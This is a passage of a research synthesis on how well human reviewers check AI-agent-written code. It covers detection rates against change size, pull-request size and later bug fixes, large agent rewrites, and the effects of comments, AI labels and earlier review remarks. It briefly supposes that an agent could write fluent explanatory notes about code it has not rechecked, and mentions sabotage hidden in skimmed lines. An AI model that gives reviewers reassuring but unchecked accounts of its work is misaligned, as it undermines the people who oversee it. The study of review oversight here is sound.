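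| | Small change | Large change B | Large change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Defects present | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number found | 1.76 | 3.50 | 3.16 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 15 | 6 |
| Average time (minutes) | 8.5 | 26.9 | 23.9 |

Reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes, but SmartBear's measure, defect density, would have greatly exaggerated the drop. From the small change to the longest one, the detection rate fell by about two fifths, while density fell by almost nine tenths. Between the two large changes, density more than halved, but the detection rate stayed the same.

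Some defects are harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type of defect across changes. In this type, a call passes two inputs to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers found the defect in the small change 76% of the time. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A as their first large change, 36% found a defect of the same type there. Ten of these 25 found the defect in the small change but missed the one in the large change, and none found only the one in the large change.

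Part of the reason is probably that people spent less time on each line. On average, they spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on change B and 3 on change A. Reviewing time was also the best predictor of how many defects a person found, and each additional 15 minutes was associated with roughly one more defect. This is a correlation between people, and the more conscientious reviewers may have been both slower and better at finding defects.

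Change A doesn't fit well with any rule based on lines of code. People reviewed it at about 1,230 lines an hour, fast enough that SmartBear would conclude they weren't looking at the code. Yet they found as large a share of its defects as in change B, which was half as long. Baum and colleagues explain that change A contained a lot of code that had only moved, while change B was algorithmically more complex. Reviewers can pass quickly over moved code once they recognise it, so it takes less time per line than new logic.

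The researchers also wanted to know whether large changes overload *working memory*, the short-term memory people use to combine information. They measured it in 45 of the participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that require combining knowledge from several parts of the code (a correlation of 0.24), though some high scorers still found few of them. Only 6 of the 22 defects were of this kind. For the other defects, the correlation was almost zero (−0.01).

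If overload caused the drop in detection on larger changes, the drop should have been greater for reviewers with weaker memories. The data showed no reliable sign of this, so Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers had too much to keep in mind or just put less effort into each line. The memory result does suggest that extra length might hurt most when it separates pieces of code that the reader must compare. If an agent puts 200 lines of routine checks between a function and the code that calls it, the reader has more to remember while comparing the two. The same 200 lines at the end of the file would probably do less harm.

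The small change always came first, so tiredness could have lowered the results for the large ones. It doesn't seem to have had much effect on how often people caught the swapped inputs, because they found that defect in change A slightly more often when they reviewed it last (40%) than when it was their first large review (36%). But from the first large review to the second, the average time fell from 30 minutes to 21, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0.

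Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. On average they had done worse on the small change, so the experiment may understate how much ordinary reviewers struggle with large ones. The participants also didn't know the project, the defects were much denser than usual, and the experiment used only three code changes. It is good evidence that size can lower the detection rate, but its rates of 59% and 35% are not estimates for other teams.

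### Pull request size and later bug fixes

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in real projects. They collected 330,343 merged pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects and checked which files received comments and which later needed a bug fix. They measured size in files, so their results are only indirect evidence about an agent that writes more lines in the same files.

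Judging by their comments, reviewers spread their attention more thinly in larger pull requests. Each additional file cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Among files that received comments, each additional file cut the expected number per file by 1.7%.

The first effect grows quickly with the number of files. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that each file in a two-file pull request has a 50% chance of getting a comment. That chance falls to about 32% with ten files and about 16% with twenty. The expected number of files with comments is one in the two-file pull request and about three in both larger ones. Under this model, reviewers do more work as a pull request grows, up to a point, but the work grows more slowly than the number of files.

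Large pull requests may simply contain more files that need no comment, such as files where the author only updated a name. The 8.7% figure is therefore consistent with falling coverage but doesn't measure it.

More surprisingly, more than 60% of files from pull requests that changed two or three files later appeared in a bug fix. The figure was 35.1% for pull requests with ten files and above 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context to judge the code, while very large ones divide their attention among too many changes.

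How much weight this can bear depends on what the study counted as a bug:

1. For each file, the researchers listed the pull requests that had changed it, in order.
2. They marked a pull request as a bug fix if a message attached to one of its commits contained a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash".
3. If a bug-fixing commit changed the file in the next pull request on its list, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug in that file.

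Two people checked a sample of 384 commit messages and agreed with nearly all of the labels, so the second step seems reliable. The third step is much weaker, because the fix may address a fault that predated the earlier pull request or a requirement that came up after it. The method marked 57% of the files as buggy, which would be surprisingly high if reviewers had missed a real defect in each one.

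The sample also contained only files that someone changed again, so the "bug rate" is the share of next changes that were bug fixes. This rate can fall when a team adds many features to a file, even if the file doesn't become more reliable.

The high rate in small pull requests could have other explanations. Many small pull requests may themselves be bug fixes, and a troublesome file can go through several in a row. Each fix would count against the one before it, however carefully that one was reviewed. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often it changed, both of which predict faults. They got similar results when they analyzed only program code, so documentation and configuration files are less likely to have caused the pattern.

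The number of files also had a very weak overall association with later bug fixes, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). With more than 750,000 file records, even a tiny association is statistically significant. The dip at exactly ten files is surprisingly large given the weak overall association, and could be partly due to one busy project that often makes routine ten-file changes. Rahman, Codabux and Roy advise against treating ten files as a target.

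The study mainly examined the order of the files. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and a reviewer who starts at the top may be tired or out of time before reaching the end. Files in first position later appeared in bug fixes 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those in thirtieth position. The average position was only slightly later for files marked as buggy (8.95) than for the others (8.58).

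Position is also confounded with size, because only a pull request with at least thirty files has a thirtieth file. Names may matter too, if files early in the alphabet tend to do different jobs from those late in it. In the researchers' earlier survey, only 42.4% of developers said they followed the default order at all. A controlled experiment on file order found a much larger effect, so the weak result here may be partly due to the study's rough measures of reading order and bugs.

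Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment than other files, after adjusting for the size of the pull request. Reviewers may have sensed which files were risky but missed some of their defects. Alternatively, difficult files may both get more comments and need more fixes.

### How much clearer a longer version has to be

The experiment gives good reason to think that people read large changes less closely, and the repository data are consistent with this. Verbose code might still be worth the extra reading if it makes defects easier to recognise. How much easier it would need to make them depends on how much time the reviewer has.

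Imagine a reviewer with one hour who reads 400 lines an hour, and an agent that could write the same feature in 400 lines or in 1,200. The reviewer can read all of the short version but only a third of the long one. If both contain the same number of defects, spread evenly, then:

- detection rate for the short version = 1 × recognition
- detection rate for the long version = 1/3 × recognition

Reviewers therefore have to recognise three times as large a share of the defects they read in the long version to find the same share overall as in the short one. If they recognise 30% of the defects they read in the short version, they would have to recognise 90% in the long one. If they already recognise more than a third in the short version, they can't find as large a share in the long one, because recognition can't go above 100%. Baum and colleagues' participants found 59% of the defects in the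 31-line change, so they must have recognised at least about that share of the defects they read in it.

The longer version's disadvantage shrinks as reviewers get more time. In two hours, a reviewer can read two thirds of it, and would have to recognize defects in the code they read at 1.5 times the rate to find as many as in the short version. In three hours, they can read all of it, so the extra length only makes the review take longer. If review time is fixed, a rise in lines per change like the 106% that Houck reported for Meta would cut the share of the code that reviewers read by about half.

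The calculation so far assumes that reviewers spend nine seconds on every line. But the 800 extra lines might be comments, repeated checks or other material that people read faster than dense logic. The next table shows how the break-even point changes if the first 400 lines still take nine seconds each and the extra lines take less.

| Time per extra line, compared with an ordinary line | Time to read the long version in full | Recognition needed, compared with the short version |
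|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 hours | 3 times |
| Half | 2 hours | 2 times |
| A quarter | 1.5 hours | 1.5 times |
| A tenth | 1.2 hours | 1.2 times |

Explicit code could even take no longer to read than dense code. If an agent spells out each dense nine-second line as three simple lines that take three seconds each, the resulting 1,200 lines take an hour to read, the same as the dense version, and any gain in recognition is a benefit. The time a person needs to read the whole change properly is what matters, and line count is at best a rough guide to it, as the two large changes in the experiment showed.

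Reviewers also don't have to read from top to bottom. If they pick out a third of the long version that contains two thirds of the defects, their recognition rate has to be only 1.5 times that for the short version to find the same share. This works when they can tell which lines are risky, but much less well against sabotage hidden in lines that everyone skims. Suppose the extra lines take a tenth of the usual time because reviewers barely look at them. The break-even point is then 1.2, but defects in those lines, which make up two thirds of the change, have little chance of being found.

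Assuming that both versions contain the same number of defects may also make the long one look better than it is. Suppose instead that both have one defect per 100 lines and that reviewers recognise 60% of the defects in the code they read. The short version, at 400 lines, has 4 defects, of which the reviewer finds 2.4 on average and misses 1.6. The long version, at 1,200 lines, has 12 defects, and a reviewer who reads only 400 of those lines again finds 2.4 on average but misses 9.6. A manager who counted only the defects found would think the two reviews had gone equally well.

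### Reading code at the rate agents produce it

These examples involve a few hundred lines, but agents now write far more than that in a single project. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with support from a team. At 400 lines an hour, reading the code once would take one person 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks at 40 hours a week.

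Toub estimated that the project took roughly three weeks of his own time. To read all the new code in that time, he would have had to read more than 6,600 lines an hour. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) gives the total as 128 pull requests over 14.5 weeks, with human review and automated testing. If those pull requests carried all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, and Toub's team would have needed three or four people reading full time to keep up.

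The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was more extreme. According to *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, merged 1,009,257 lines of agent-written Rust as one pull request in May 2026. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take about 2,500 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that each commit first went through two adversarial reviews, at a stage when parallel agents were porting about 535,000 lines of the old code in two days, which was too fast for anyone to read the code closely.

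The new version of Bun passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Other developers then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in it, passages where the programmer takes over some of the memory-safety checks that Rust normally performs. These are an obvious place for a human reviewer to start, but checking them all would take more than 220 hours even at one minute each, which is probably too little.

A team can also decide in advance how much code people will read. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues that review is very productive in small amounts, with a person finding about one defect every ten minutes in the first hour of the day if they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time. The post suggests that if a team produces more than about 300 lines per developer per day, people should review the most important 300 and might leave the rest unreviewed. Over the 14.5 weeks of GitHub's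 rewrite, this would come to about 22,000 lines for each developer, or less than 3% of the new code. A team of ten would read about 27%. Whether that is enough depends on how well they choose which lines to read, and an average detection rate for those lines doesn't apply to the other 73%.

Teams can also slow the agents down. In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, a developer describes moving a command-line tool from Python to Rust with an AI model. The model could have generated the code in a few days, but the team took three weeks because it split the work into pull requests of a few hundred lines, each short enough to review in one sitting. The developer could not write Rust, so reading alone would have given little protection, and the team relied on running the old and new versions side by side and comparing what they did.

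That comparison is possible because a rewrite has a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex describes rewrites as especially suitable for agents for this reason, although agents tend to miss behaviour that the old program never made explicit. A new feature has no earlier version for comparison, so a team that can't read all of the code needs another way to decide what behaviour is correct.

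## What comments, explanations and AI labels do to a reviewer's judgment

When reviewers have no earlier version of a program to compare with, they often rely on what someone has written about the code. Coding agents produce a lot of this text, including comments, descriptions of the change and explanations of why it works. Some teams also label AI-written code. This text and these labels can affect where reviewers look and what they expect to find, even though they don't change what the program does.

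### How a comment can expose a mistake or hide it

This function works out the delivery fee for an online order:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    # Orders of 50 or more ship free.
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

According to the comment, an order of exactly 50 ships free, but the code charges 5 for delivery. Without the comment, a reviewer would have no reason to object, because free delivery only above 50 is also a sensible rule. The comment records what the author intended, so the reviewer can check the code against it.

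The same comment can also make the mistake easier to miss. A reviewer who reads it first already knows what the next line is for and may look at that line only long enough to see that it compares the total with 50.

Now suppose the comment were "Large orders ship free". This is true of the code above and would still be true if the code used `>=`, so it doesn't help a reader decide what should happen at exactly 50. The reader may still feel that they have understood the line.

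A reviewer who notices a mismatch between a comment and the code still has to work out which is wrong, because developers often change code and forget to update the comment. Radmanesh and Imani (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, used GPT-3.5 to find changes that left comments and code inconsistent. These changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a change that introduced a bug. The difference was largest right after the inconsistency appeared, then faded. Outdated comments may have misled the next developer, but a team in a hurry could also neglect its comments and write more bugs.

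In AI-written code, a comment that contradicts the code may be less common than one that repeats the code's mistake, because an agent usually writes both together. If it misreads a request for free delivery at "50 or more" as "more than 50", the comment and the code will agree and both will be wrong. The reviewer needs the original request to catch this.

### An experiment with 86 programmers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether explanations help people judge AI-written assertions. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks whether something is true and stops the program with an error if it isn't. All the assertions in the experiment were postconditions, which check a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions like these instead of the full program, since there is much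 less to read. This only works if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

The 86 participants were Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each completed an online survey of ten items, which took 45 to 60 minutes. Each item had a short function with a written description, an assertion about the function's result and, in most cases, a comment explaining the assertion. Participants assumed that the function was correct, judged whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

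The researchers used 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI made for testing AI models. For each function they had one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is incorrect if it can fail even when the function returns the right answer.

For example, one function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion computes the expected result from the first list but keeps any duplicates. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion for this function, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it.

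This was the most extreme case, but the overall results went in the same direction. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which are false approvals. They could partly tell the two apart, but they leaned towards accepting.

The value of an approval then depends on how many assertions are wrong before review. If half are wrong and people accept assertions at these rates, about 41% of the accepted ones will be wrong. If one in ten is wrong, review will lower the error rate only from 10% to about 7%, and it will also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions.

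Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Their response times did differ. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while people who accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, people took about the same time whether or not they answered correctly. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience with programming, Python, assertions or AI models made people more accurate.

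### What the explanations did

Each assertion came in five versions, one with no comment and four with different kinds of comment. The table shows how the comments related to the correct assertion in the example. That assertion checks that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates.

| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Example | Estimated average response time (seconds) |
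|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94 |
| Exact | Gives the same requirements | Elements are in both lists, sorted and unique | 115 |
| Over-specified | Adds a requirement | Elements must also appear exactly once in each list | 110 |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement | Elements are in both lists and sorted | 112 |
| Incorrect | Adds one requirement and leaves out others | The result contains every element the lists share | 105 |

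Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Participants with a comment were not significantly more accurate than those without one, even when the comment matched the assertion exactly, and those with a comment spent 12% to 21% longer on each item.

Under-specified comments seem to have done some harm. The odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower with an under-specified comment than with an exact one (p = 0.037). Participants were also more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 vs. 3.99). They were less accurate (54.3% vs. 62.7%), but the researchers describe this difference as only anecdotal.

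The harm is less certain than the tendency to accept incorrect assertions. The researchers made several comparisons between kinds of comment without correcting for their number, so a p-value of 0.037 can easily arise by chance. The experiment had about 720 usable responses, roughly 140 for each kind of comment, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from good comments.

Comments that omitted a requirement did clearer damage than comments that were plainly wrong, possibly because a wrong comment contradicts the assertion and makes the reader look again. An under-specified comment is accurate but incomplete, so a reader can check each part of it against the assertion without thinking about what it omits. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

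In a follow-up study, ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the description or comment first and then went through the code to confirm their understanding. Many compared the requirements one by one. This worked well when a requirement was missing altogether. One participant, for example, quickly noticed that an assertion didn't check for whole numbers. It is less useful for an assertion like the one with duplicates, where every requirement seems to be present and the mistake shows up only for certain inputs.

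Trying an input that might make the assertion fail would reveal that kind of mistake. Participants did this in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an existing suspicion. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases, and those cases accounted for 7 of their 11 mistakes.

### From one assertion to a whole program

Reviewers of ordinary code probably also tend to accept plausible logic, and their confidence is probably also a poor guide to their accuracy. Neither problem seems to depend on anything specific to assertions. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same misplaced confidence among people who submitted code with a hidden defect.

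The experiment doesn't show that comments would be equally useless in a whole program, or that removing them would do no harm. Every item in the experiment already included a written description of what the function should do, so the comment was a second explanation. In the delivery example, the comment is the only record of the intended rule, and without it a reviewer has nothing to check the code against.

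The comments also restated what an assertion checked, rather than explaining why someone wanted the check. Readers of a large program often need to know why a strange-looking step exists or which part of a change is risky. A comment can't do much to direct attention when there is only one line to look at. In a 1,000-line change, a good description could improve coverage by sending the reader to the right file, but a bad one could send them to the wrong file.

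A reviewer's task also differs from the one in the experiment. Participants had to judge one line, and half of those lines were wrong. A reviewer has to search many lines, most of them fine, and can approve the change without deciding about any particular line. Kaufman and Murali expect the problems to be worse in more complex code. This is plausible, since a comment on longer code can omit more, but they tested only single functions.

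Kaufman and Murali also cite other experiments, with mixed results. In one by Börstler and Paech, comments made code seem more readable but did not necessarily help people understand it. Wu and colleagues found that annotations improved understanding when they contained assertions that a computer had formally verified. Readers could rely on those assertions being true, which is not the case with ordinary AI-written comments. Li, Treude and Turel found that comments can make programmers more willing to use AI-generated JavaScript. That helps when the code is good, but comments may also make people more willing to use bad code.

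### Notes that authors wrote for reviewers at Cisco

Comments can also sit outside the code, as notes from the author to the reviewer. SmartBear looked at these in its study at Cisco. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which is SmartBear's own account, authors added such notes before about 15% of the reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in these changes than in the others. The company had not expected this, and saw two opposite ways to explain it:

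- Authors retraced their steps as they wrote the notes, and fixed their own mistakes before anyone else saw the code.
- The notes steered reviewers past the mistakes. If an author points out where the code calls a certain function, the reviewer confirms that it does, and doesn't ask whether it should.

Both explanations predict the same low count, because the study counted only the defects reviewers found. To choose between them, SmartBear read 300 of the annotated reviews. It found many cases where reviewers argued with the notes or thought about effects elsewhere in the program, and concluded that the programmers had caught their own mistakes.

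SmartBear's reading shows that the notes didn't stop reviewers from thinking altogether, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed. A reviewer can dispute one note and accept the next without checking it. *The Importance of First Impressions*, a post on mikeconley.ca, the blog that discussed the Cisco study sceptically, argues that notes make reviewers see the code from the author's point of view. The post reports that SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, acknowledged in an email that the conclusion did not come from a controlled experiment and suffered from selection bias. Careful authors may be more likely to write notes.

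The numbers are also less striking than they first appear. According to the book about the study, quoted on mikeconley.ca, annotated changes never had more than 30 defects per thousand lines and most commonly had none. But reviewers found no defects in 61% of the whole sample, so that was the most common result overall. Defect density was also lower in larger changes, so if authors mostly annotated those, annotated changes would have had lower densities even if the notes had no effect.

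What the notes contained is also uncertain. Jack Ganssle, reviewing SmartBear's book in Dr. Dobb's *Code Inspection Book*, couldn't tell from it what annotating meant or how it differed from decent commenting. He still thought that explaining code to someone else would make authors think harder and find their own problems.

If so, it matters who writes the explanation. A developer who asks an agent to write the notes hasn't gone back over the code. The agent might find a mistake as it writes, but it could also produce a fluent account of code it hasn't rechecked. The team would then lose the benefit SmartBear described, and the notes could still steer the reviewer.

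The blog post proposes giving two groups of reviewers the same code, one with the notes and one without, and counting the defects each group finds. It also proposes testing whether one reviewer's remarks influence the next reviewer. Two later experiments resembled the second test, but neither examined notes from the code's author.

### Remarks from an earlier reviewer

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review a short Java change containing three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. Some participants could see a remark, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers checked whether participants found the other two.

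In one version, the remark concerned a bug that reviewers rarely look for. The code would crash if another part of the program passed it an empty value, and reviewers tend to assume that the other part has already checked for this. Of the 21 people who saw the remark, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the other version, the remark concerned a type of bug that people normally look for, and seeing it made no significant difference.

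The researchers had expected the remark to distract people from the other type of bug. In the first version, 14 of 21 people (67%) found that bug with the remark and 14 of 17 (82%) found it without. The difference was not statistically significant, and Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing remarks act as helpful reminders. The evidence that the remark worked as a reminder is strong, but the evidence that it didn't distract people is much weaker, because with so few people a real drop of 15 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

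Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from logic bugs to duplicated code and misleading documentation, and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Developers did a third of the reviews without help and started another third from a review written by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automated.

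Developers who received a ChatGPT review kept most of the issues it raised. Their finished reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone, but the median share of planted issues found was 50% in both groups. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted issues on average, so these developers added very little.

By a rough calculation, if they had searched for the remaining 58% as successfully as people working alone, they would have found about half of it and reached roughly 71% overall. Part of the shortfall may have been because the issues GPT-4 missed were harder for people too. Tufano and colleagues also saw a change in where people looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly the lines it had already pointed to.

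AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so they would probably leave fewer issues for a person to find. Developers who received the complete list of planted issues usually reported all of them. But they saved no time, because they still had to check each remark against the code, and they were no more confident than developers working alone. The benefit depended on how complete the list was, which a reviewer usually can't know.

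The number of remarks may explain why the two experiments differ. A single remark about an unusual bug gives the reviewer something new to look for, while a long list can make the search seem finished. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, so that it adds to what the person found without affecting where they look.

Both experiments also used remarks that pointed out problems, whereas a coding agent's comments and descriptions mostly explain why its code is right. These may be more likely to reassure a reviewer than to make them wary, but neither experiment tested this.

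### Labelling code as AI-written

Labeling code as AI-written might make reviewers more careful, even though the label doesn't explain the code. Rahman and colleagues note that many open-source projects that allow AI assistance require contributors to disclose it. Researchers test the label's effect by giving reviewers the same code with different labels, so that any difference in how reviewers treat it comes from the label.

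Early experiments suggested that a machine label makes people less willing to accept code. In one, Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who studied duplicated code) told 37 students that a man, a woman or an automated repair program had written each pull request. Rahman and colleagues report that the students accepted the machine-labelled ones less often, although the association was small. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) reports that some students justified this by calling the machine-labelled code too complex and hard to understand. People had actually written that code, so the label seems to have influenced how readable the students found it. This is another reason not to treat opinions about readability as a measure of the code itself.

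Other early experiments tracked participants' eye movements. Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a change. Whether this is wise depends on how good the tests are. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, and told only some of them that an AI had written it. The students who were told searched more, looked back and forth between the code and comments more often, and did better on some measures. This is the best evidence that a label can help, but the students were repairing code rather than deciding whether to approve it. In a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, which did measure approval, the label had no statistically supported effect.

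In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how practitioners read code labelled as AI-generated. They asked 32 people from 20 software organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. All the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. In two of the files, one or two passages had a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

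An eye tracker recorded fixations and saccades. A *fixation* is a moment when the eye rests on one spot, in this study for more than 200 milliseconds. Total fixation time shows how long someone spends taking in a passage. A *saccade* is the jump between two fixations. Long jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, so the researchers used saccade length to measure thoroughness.

Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a complex 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage with nested conditions. It made almost no difference on short, simple passages. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps didn't change, so by this measure they had read it in the same way for longer.

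The researchers planted faults in the files but did not evaluate whether participants found them, so we can't tell from the study whether the label affected detection. The extra time might well have helped. Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, and people who reviewed for longer in the experiment by Baum and colleagues also found more. The length of eye movements is only one sign of careful reading, since someone who stops to think about a condition may read more carefully without changing how far their eyes jump.

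Besides marking the code as AI-written, the label included the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and the researchers highlighted the whole block on screen. Any of these could have drawn attention, so a small tag reading "AI-generated" might have less effect.

### The prompt as something to check against

Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt in their review, although the researchers had included it mainly to make the label look realistic. Five treated it as a requirement, going back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the code did what was asked. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it before the code to learn what the code was for. Two did both.

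People used the prompt in the same two ways as the comment in the delivery example. Those who treated it as a requirement tested the code against it, while those who treated it as documentation used it to form an expectation about the code. Treating the prompt as a requirement can reveal a mismatch. In one file, a label quoted a request to convert Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function was about converting to Fahrenheit. A reader who compares the two will notice the difference and can then check which one the code follows.

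If an agent misunderstands a request, its comments will probably repeat the misunderstanding, but the prompt won't, because it was written before the code. A prompt can still be vague, and one study participant criticised one for being unclear. An agent's work may also come from a long conversation in which the person changed their mind several times. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the full history where reviewers can open it, instead of pasting prompts into the code as comments.

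The label also changed what some people looked for. Twenty participants said they used the same criteria for all the code, but the other twelve adjusted theirs. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. So a label could make one reviewer more likely to catch a logic error and another less likely, even if both spend longer on the code.

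### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI, so that they could compare each person's answers for the two. Respondents wanted more evidence for AI-authored changes, and different kinds of evidence.

| Respondents who chose this answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Would approve once they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
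| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block the change if they couldn't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the difficult logic themselves to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The first two rows show what most often convinces respondents to approve a change. For AI code, fewer named tests and more named their own reasoning. More respondents ran or inspected tests for AI code than for human code, but they were less willing to treat passing tests as enough. Of the 158 who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, about 16% complained of weak or misleading evidence, including shallow tests and overconfident explanations. About 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented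 constraints and earlier technical decisions.

Respondents also gave less weight to explanations. When ranking eight activities by time taken, they put understanding the change from its description about one place lower for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones, and running the code about one place higher. If they actually work this way, a long AI-written description will influence them less than it might a more trusting reader.

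More respondents said that reasoning through the critical cases would convince them to approve AI code than human code, but fewer said they verify AI code's difficult logic by simulating it mentally (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human code). These answers are hard to reconcile, though respondents may do the reasoning by running the code or rewriting parts of it. They chose roughly three ways of verifying each kind of code, so their extra caution about AI code seems to be more about which checks they trust than how many they do.

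### Stated caution and observed behaviour

These answers are self-reports, and asking people about human code and AI code side by side encourages them to describe a difference, although respondents could report none. Studies of behaviour find smaller changes or different ones.

Duma and colleagues found that people take part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as other people's. If reviewers were as cautious as they say, they should take part more often when the pull request comes from an agent. The survey respondents chose to answer questions about code review, so they may be more conscientious than the maintainers of an average open-source project.

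*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found in its repository data that 31% of human feedback on human-written code was aimed at understanding the code, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers of agents' code more often made a suggestion without asking a question or naming a weakness (32.6%, compared with 11.7%). Together with the mild tone that Huang and colleagues found in comments on agents' pull requests, these differences could look like complacency.

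But there is a more ordinary explanation for the missing questions. Reviewers ask a colleague about the purpose of code because the colleague knows the answer. When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody who knows, and it can be quicker to tell the agent what to change. The survey results are consistent with this explanation, as 70.9% of respondents said they ask for clarification of difficult logic in human-authored changes, but only 50.0% said they do so for AI-authored ones. The share who would stop a review because nobody clearly owned the code was 14.6% for human-authored changes and 29.3% for AI-authored ones. Reviewers who ask fewer questions may therefore still want to check the code but have lost one way of doing so.

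The eye-tracking study partly supports the survey. People did spend more time on complex code when they thought an AI had written it, but the study didn't show the closer reading that some of them described.

More than half of the survey respondents said that their own reasoning most often convinces them to approve AI-authored code. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment on assertions, participants had only their own reasoning to rely on, and they confidently approved half of the incorrect assertions, even though each was a single line shown beside the function and its description. Reviewers who rely on reasoning might do better if they tried inputs that could break the code before deciding whether it looks right, since the programmers who thought aloud mostly tried such inputs only after they had begun to suspect a mistake.

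## Splitting code into small functions, files and changes

Reasoning about code is easier when there is less of it to keep in mind at once, so programmers divide it into parts. A coding agent can do this at three levels, and people call all of them separation:

- It can write many short functions in one file instead of a few long ones.
- It can spread the logic over many files.
- It can submit a large piece of work as several pull requests instead of one.

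Short functions probably have little effect on coverage, because the code stays in one place and its total length barely changes. They should help recognition, since a reader can check a short function against its name. Spreading logic over several files hurts coverage more, because the reader must open each file and may stop before the last one. It can also hurt recognition, because the reader has to remember one file while looking at another. Splitting the work into several pull requests can raise coverage if each gets its own review time and perhaps its own reviewer, but each reviewer may then see only part of the work.

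At all three levels, a boundary can hide a mistake in how the parts fit together.

### A wrong limit in one function or two

This function adds a person to a group:

```python
def add_member(group, person):
    # A group can have at most 10 members.
    if len(group) <= 10:
        group.append(person)
```

If the group already has ten members, the check passes and an eleventh person joins. The check and the addition are on neighbouring lines, so a reviewer who tries the number 10 will see the problem.

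Now suppose an agent moves the check into a function of its own, in another file:

```python
# groups.py
def within_limit(group):
    # A group can have at most 10 members.
    return len(group) <= 10

# signup.py
def add_member(group, person):
    if within_limit(group):
        group.append(person)
```

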